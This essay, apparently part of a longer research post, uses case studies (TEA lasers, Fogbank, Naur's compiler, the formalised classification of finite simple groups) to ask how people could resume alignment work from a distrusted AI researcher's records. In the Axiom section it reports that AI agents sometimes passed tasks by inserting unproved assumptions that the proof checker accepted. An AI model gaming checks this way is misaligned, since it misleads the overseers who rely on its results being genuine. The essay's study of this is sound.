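Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven in Britain that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed researchers at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories in his study learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff.

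Researchers deliberately left some details out of the papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other details were missing because nobody thought to include them. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct, but such diagrams don't show how far apart the parts should be, so someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The connecting wire would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working.

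Experts could also pass on requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes shaped roughly using templates and a file, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes. Collins estimated that sharing this information would have saved about six months and £2,000.

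Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the experts didn't fully understand their own TEA lasers. One developer had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. But experience still mattered a lot. On two occasions, people described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a TEA laser.

The study is weaker evidence about thorough records, because laboratories were competing and the early articles served mainly to claim credit for the invention. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and Collins didn't yet know whether the laboratory had succeeded. Reinvention was also possible, since a French laboratory and a British defence laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

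Recovery can take much longer when personal contact is difficult. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat the measurement. Collins attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge, and also discusses how scientists come to trust one another's results. Someone who fails to repeat a measurement can't easily tell whether they lack the skill or the original measurement was wrong. People who inherited results from a distrusted AAR would have even more reason to doubt them, and might abandon a sound method.

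### A material whose makers had left

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a US nuclear warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads, had to make Fogbank again when it refurbished the W76 in the 2000s. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the problems in March 2009. According to a passage quoted by Fox News, the NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

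The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers and scientists at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee had tried and failed for several years to duplicate a material used in the W76 warhead. GAO found that the NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO later noted that the W76 programme was complete, so the NNSA recovered from losing the ability to make the material.

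Sources disagree about how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. An NNSA spokesman said the agency had not lost its crucial skills, though retaining experienced scientists and training new ones were a continuing concern. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, argued that the newspaper had misdescribed the causes and drawn unsupported conclusions about the technical health of American weapons laboratories. It cited GAO's finding that the government had mismanaged costs, schedules and technical risks.

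Both explanations are probably partly right. GAO says the NNSA had a strategy for managing the risk of manufacturing problems but failed to carry it out effectively, so poor management worsened the effects of the missing records and staff. A laboratory with a plan for resuming AI research could make the same mistake if it didn't test the plan beforehand.

### Why full documentation may not be enough

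The laser builders and the NNSA had incomplete records. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur describes programmers who had good records and still went wrong. One group had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run, and it worked very well. A second group wanted to adapt it to a different computer and a slightly larger language. The first group gave them the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

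The second group proposed ways to add the new features, and the authors reviewed the proposals. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed them at length. Instead, the group proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's simplicity and power. The authors saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

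For example, suppose a compiler handles every kind of loop through one general routine. A newcomer who wants to add another kind might write a separate routine for it. The program would work, but anyone who later changed how loops behave would have to change both routines. After fifty such additions, the general routine would be of little use.

Something similar seems to have happened to the real compiler. The second group succeeded with help from the compiler's authors. Other programmers in the same organisation then took over without that help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made that structure entirely ineffective.

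Naur concluded that programmers' most important product is a "theory" of their program, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program can explain how it relates to the activity it supports and why each part is as it is. They can also see how best to change it, which requires noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could state rules for recognising such resemblances, just as nobody can for recognising faces or tunes.

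Naur therefore considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone. He thought new programmers had to work closely with people who already had the theory. If none of those people were left, he generally recommended discarding the code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. He expected this to produce a better program at no greater cost, and possibly less.

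This conclusion goes further than Naur's evidence. Programmers kept modifying the compiler for years without its authors, so although it deteriorated, it remained usable enough to extend. Successors may also need only a workable theory of their own, not the original one. Naur allowed for this when he warned that reviving a program would be costly and might produce a theory different from the authors'. His account is also partly second-hand and gives few details of the people or the code.

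Still, the deterioration Naur describes would be easy to miss in a short experiment. The developers in *Echoes of AI* each added only one feature to the code they inherited. Naur's programmers made many changes over several years, and each change could work while making the next one harder. People who inherited an AAR's training method might similarly fix each new failure by adding another stage, until nobody could tell which stages the method still needed.

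Open-source software gives a rough idea of how often projects survive the loss of their experts. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub and found 315 whose core developers had all left. New core developers took over 128 of these (41%).

That figure is little evidence of how often people fail when they try, since nobody may have tried to save many of the other 187 projects. The new developers got involved mainly because they used the software themselves. They said their main obstacles were lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the official code. It is mildly encouraging that they didn't put understanding the code first, but the survey covered only people who had succeeded, so it would not have included those who gave up because they couldn't follow the code.

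### Results that discouraged successors

A field can also lose the people who would continue it while its leading expert is still working in it. The geometer William Thurston described this in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Early in his career he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers that can curve and wind around one another. He quickly proved several major theorems. Within a few years many mathematicians had left the field, and some were advising students not to enter it because they thought he was solving its remaining problems.

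Thurston didn't think the subject was exhausted. He thought people had left it partly because his papers followed the usual conventions and relied on readers sharing background and insights that he hadn't had space to explain. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when many wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background and circulated detailed lecture notes. He thought this enabled many more people to work in that area.

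This is one person's recollection, and the two fields differed in other ways. Thurston's presence may have discouraged people as much as his writing did. But AARs could discourage people on a larger scale. If they solve problems faster than anyone can follow, few young researchers may enter the field, and a laboratory that later withdraws its AARs would have trouble finding people to read even an excellent record.

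### A proof spread over 500 articles

Mathematicians have spent decades trying to preserve the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, where combining any two gives a transformation in the collection and each one can be undone by one in the collection. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The classification sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

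About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Scientific American notes that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, describe the classification as an example of collaboration between generations, in which trust and consensus are important. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof.

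Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started to rewrite the proof of the classification of finite simple groups as a single series of books. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reported that the rewrite was only partly finished. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared to a study guide. A newcomer could use the overview to navigate the proof, but would need the full proof to repair a faulty step.

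Rewriting a proof can greatly help later readers. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof of a central result in the classification of finite simple groups. Fifteen people later turned it into a formal proof, working from two books in which other mathematicians had reorganised the argument. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that this took six years. It is one of the clearest successes for written records, though the team had a computer to check each step.

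韩 also describes a project at Tsinghua University in which AI agents formalised this result and three others between January and August 2026. The agents worked through 1,037 pages from 15 books and papers and produced about 994,000 lines of code. The books and papers often omitted conditions stated earlier, or left readers to see that two definitions were equivalent. The agents recorded failed routes to avoid repeating them, and passed doubtful points to people. In its paper, *FormaTheoria* (2026), the Tsinghua team thanks Lyons and Solomon for their discussions.

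### Axiom's 24 days

In October 2026 Axiom formalised the whole classification in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Here AI agents continued people's work, rather than people continuing an AI's. But the project still tested a record that experts had written for other experts, because Lean does not accept a proof that leaves steps for the reader to fill in.

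*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 139 source works in the initial plan for the agents and 715 papers and books for the finished project. The two totals may count different things, but the proof seems to have depended on far more of the literature than the plan covered.

*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that agents sometimes completed a task by adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted the argument because it followed from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that relied on such shortcuts. Later, dozens of agents finished only one planned task in a whole day, because the remaining tasks contained many smaller unsolved problems. Axiom's staff then divided these tasks further and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine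 to prove the original statement.

The agents also found 34 noteworthy places where Axiom had to depart from the published proof, besides many misprints and other minor errors. For example, Aschbacher and Smith stated in one lemma that two quantities were always equal, but the agents found a group for which one was 1 and the other would have had to be 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equality, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof.

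The most serious problem concerned the unbalanced group theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) gives the definitions. For a finite group *G*, *O*(*G*) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside *G*, and a normal subgroup is the kind that can be used to break *G* down.) An involution is an element *t*, other than the identity, that gives the identity when multiplied by itself. Its centralizer, *C*(*t*), consists of all the elements of *G* that give the same result whether they are multiplied by *t* on the left or the right. *G* is unbalanced if it has at least one involution *t* for which *O*(*C*(*t*)) isn't contained in *O*(*G*).

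One example is the group *G* of even rearrangements of seven objects, meaning those that an even number of swaps can produce. Let *t* swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4. The rearrangements that cycle objects 5, 6 and 7 commute with *t*, and together with the identity they form a three-element normal subgroup of *C*(*t*). Since *G* is simple, *O*(*G*) contains only the identity, so *G* is unbalanced. The theorem describes which groups can be unbalanced, so mathematicians can use it to identify a whole group from what they know about its centralizers.

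Axiom had followed a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Walter assumed that, for groups in a certain family, the simple groups inside the relevant centralizers would belong to the same family. The agents found a counterexample to this step, although the theorem itself is still true. PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements in the family, can lead to PSL₂(7), a group of 168 elements that Walter had excluded.

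Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory that Solomon developed in 1976 provided the main idea for a new route, and the agents completed it by proving a new theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 虎嗅网, explains that Axiom didn't simply use the rewritten proof because it would have brought in a great many new dependencies. Even if a later version of a body of research is clearer as a whole, people may not be able to use parts of it to repair the earlier version.

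After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used the methods of the original proof and didn't need the new theorem. So the older literature may have contained enough to repair the argument, but talking to Lyons and Solomon helped Axiom find a usable route in time.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) respond to calls to formalise all of mathematics quickly as a legacy for future generations. They are sympathetic to the aim and think a well-coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but they doubt that rapid formalisation is the best way to preserve mathematics. They warn that a poor effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

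### How the cases compare

The cases differ in how much had been written down and in how much help the people continuing the work could get from someone who already knew it.

| Case | Written record | What was missing | Time to recover | Role of living experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | Articles and reports | Layout, true tolerances, which details mattered | Some laboratories still had no working laser after 18 months | Essential in the transfers Collins traced |
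| Sapphire measurement | Published Russian results | Some of the skill needed to repeat them | About 20 years | Personal contact mattered |
| Fogbank | Few production records | Much of the manufacturing knowledge | Several years | Almost all had left |
| Naur's compiler | Code and detailed design documents | A grasp of how to extend the design | Later programmers apparently never recovered it | Extensions went well while the authors advised |
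| Unfinished case of the classification | The rest of the published proof | A proof of that case | 21 years after the 1983 announcement | Specialists wrote the missing proof |
| Walter's 1986 proof | A published argument | A valid version of one step | Less than 24 days, with AI | Two experts helped find a new route |
| Open-source projects | Public code and its history | Varied | Not reported | New core developers took over 41% |

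Most of these cases are well known, and people are more likely to write about a dramatic loss than about a team that resumed work from the manual without trouble. The table therefore probably makes recovery look harder than it usually is. The open-source figure comes from a systematic search, but it covers only popular projects and doesn't separate failed attempts from cases where nobody tried.

Feedback seems to have made a large difference. When a step failed, Lean showed the teams working on the classification where the failure was, so they could repair a long argument piece by piece. A physicist whose laser didn't work learned only that something was wrong, and the cause could be a wire that nobody had thought to mention. Alignment experiments usually give feedback more like the laser's, because a poor score doesn't show where the fault is. An AAR could make its work easier to resume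 by recording the intermediate results a successor should see at each stage. The successor could then find where their own run first differs.

An AI can also record far more than the physicists did. Alignment experiments run on computers, so the code can capture exactly how an AAR set them up. The April AARs also logged individual training settings that had failed. Such records should prevent many problems like the misplaced capacitor, where a successor fails because the record omits a physical detail. They would help less with the problem Naur described, since his programmers had documentation that discussed the right solution at length and still proposed the wrong one. Axiom's late discovery of a shorter route is a similar case. A larger record might make such oversights more common by giving people more to search.

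The readers' experience may matter more. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had. The programmers who inherited the compiler already knew how to program, and Axiom could consult two people who had worked on the classification for decades. People taking over from AARs might have less relevant experience than any of these groups, and the only expert on the inherited work could be the AI they no longer trust.

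In Collins's study, every laboratory that passed on the skill of building a laser had built a working one itself. This strengthens the case for having a few researchers rebuild AAR experiments without AI while the AARs are still in use. Those researchers could likewise teach others after the AARs were withdrawn, and they would know from experience which instructions in the record were essential and which were more precise than the work required.
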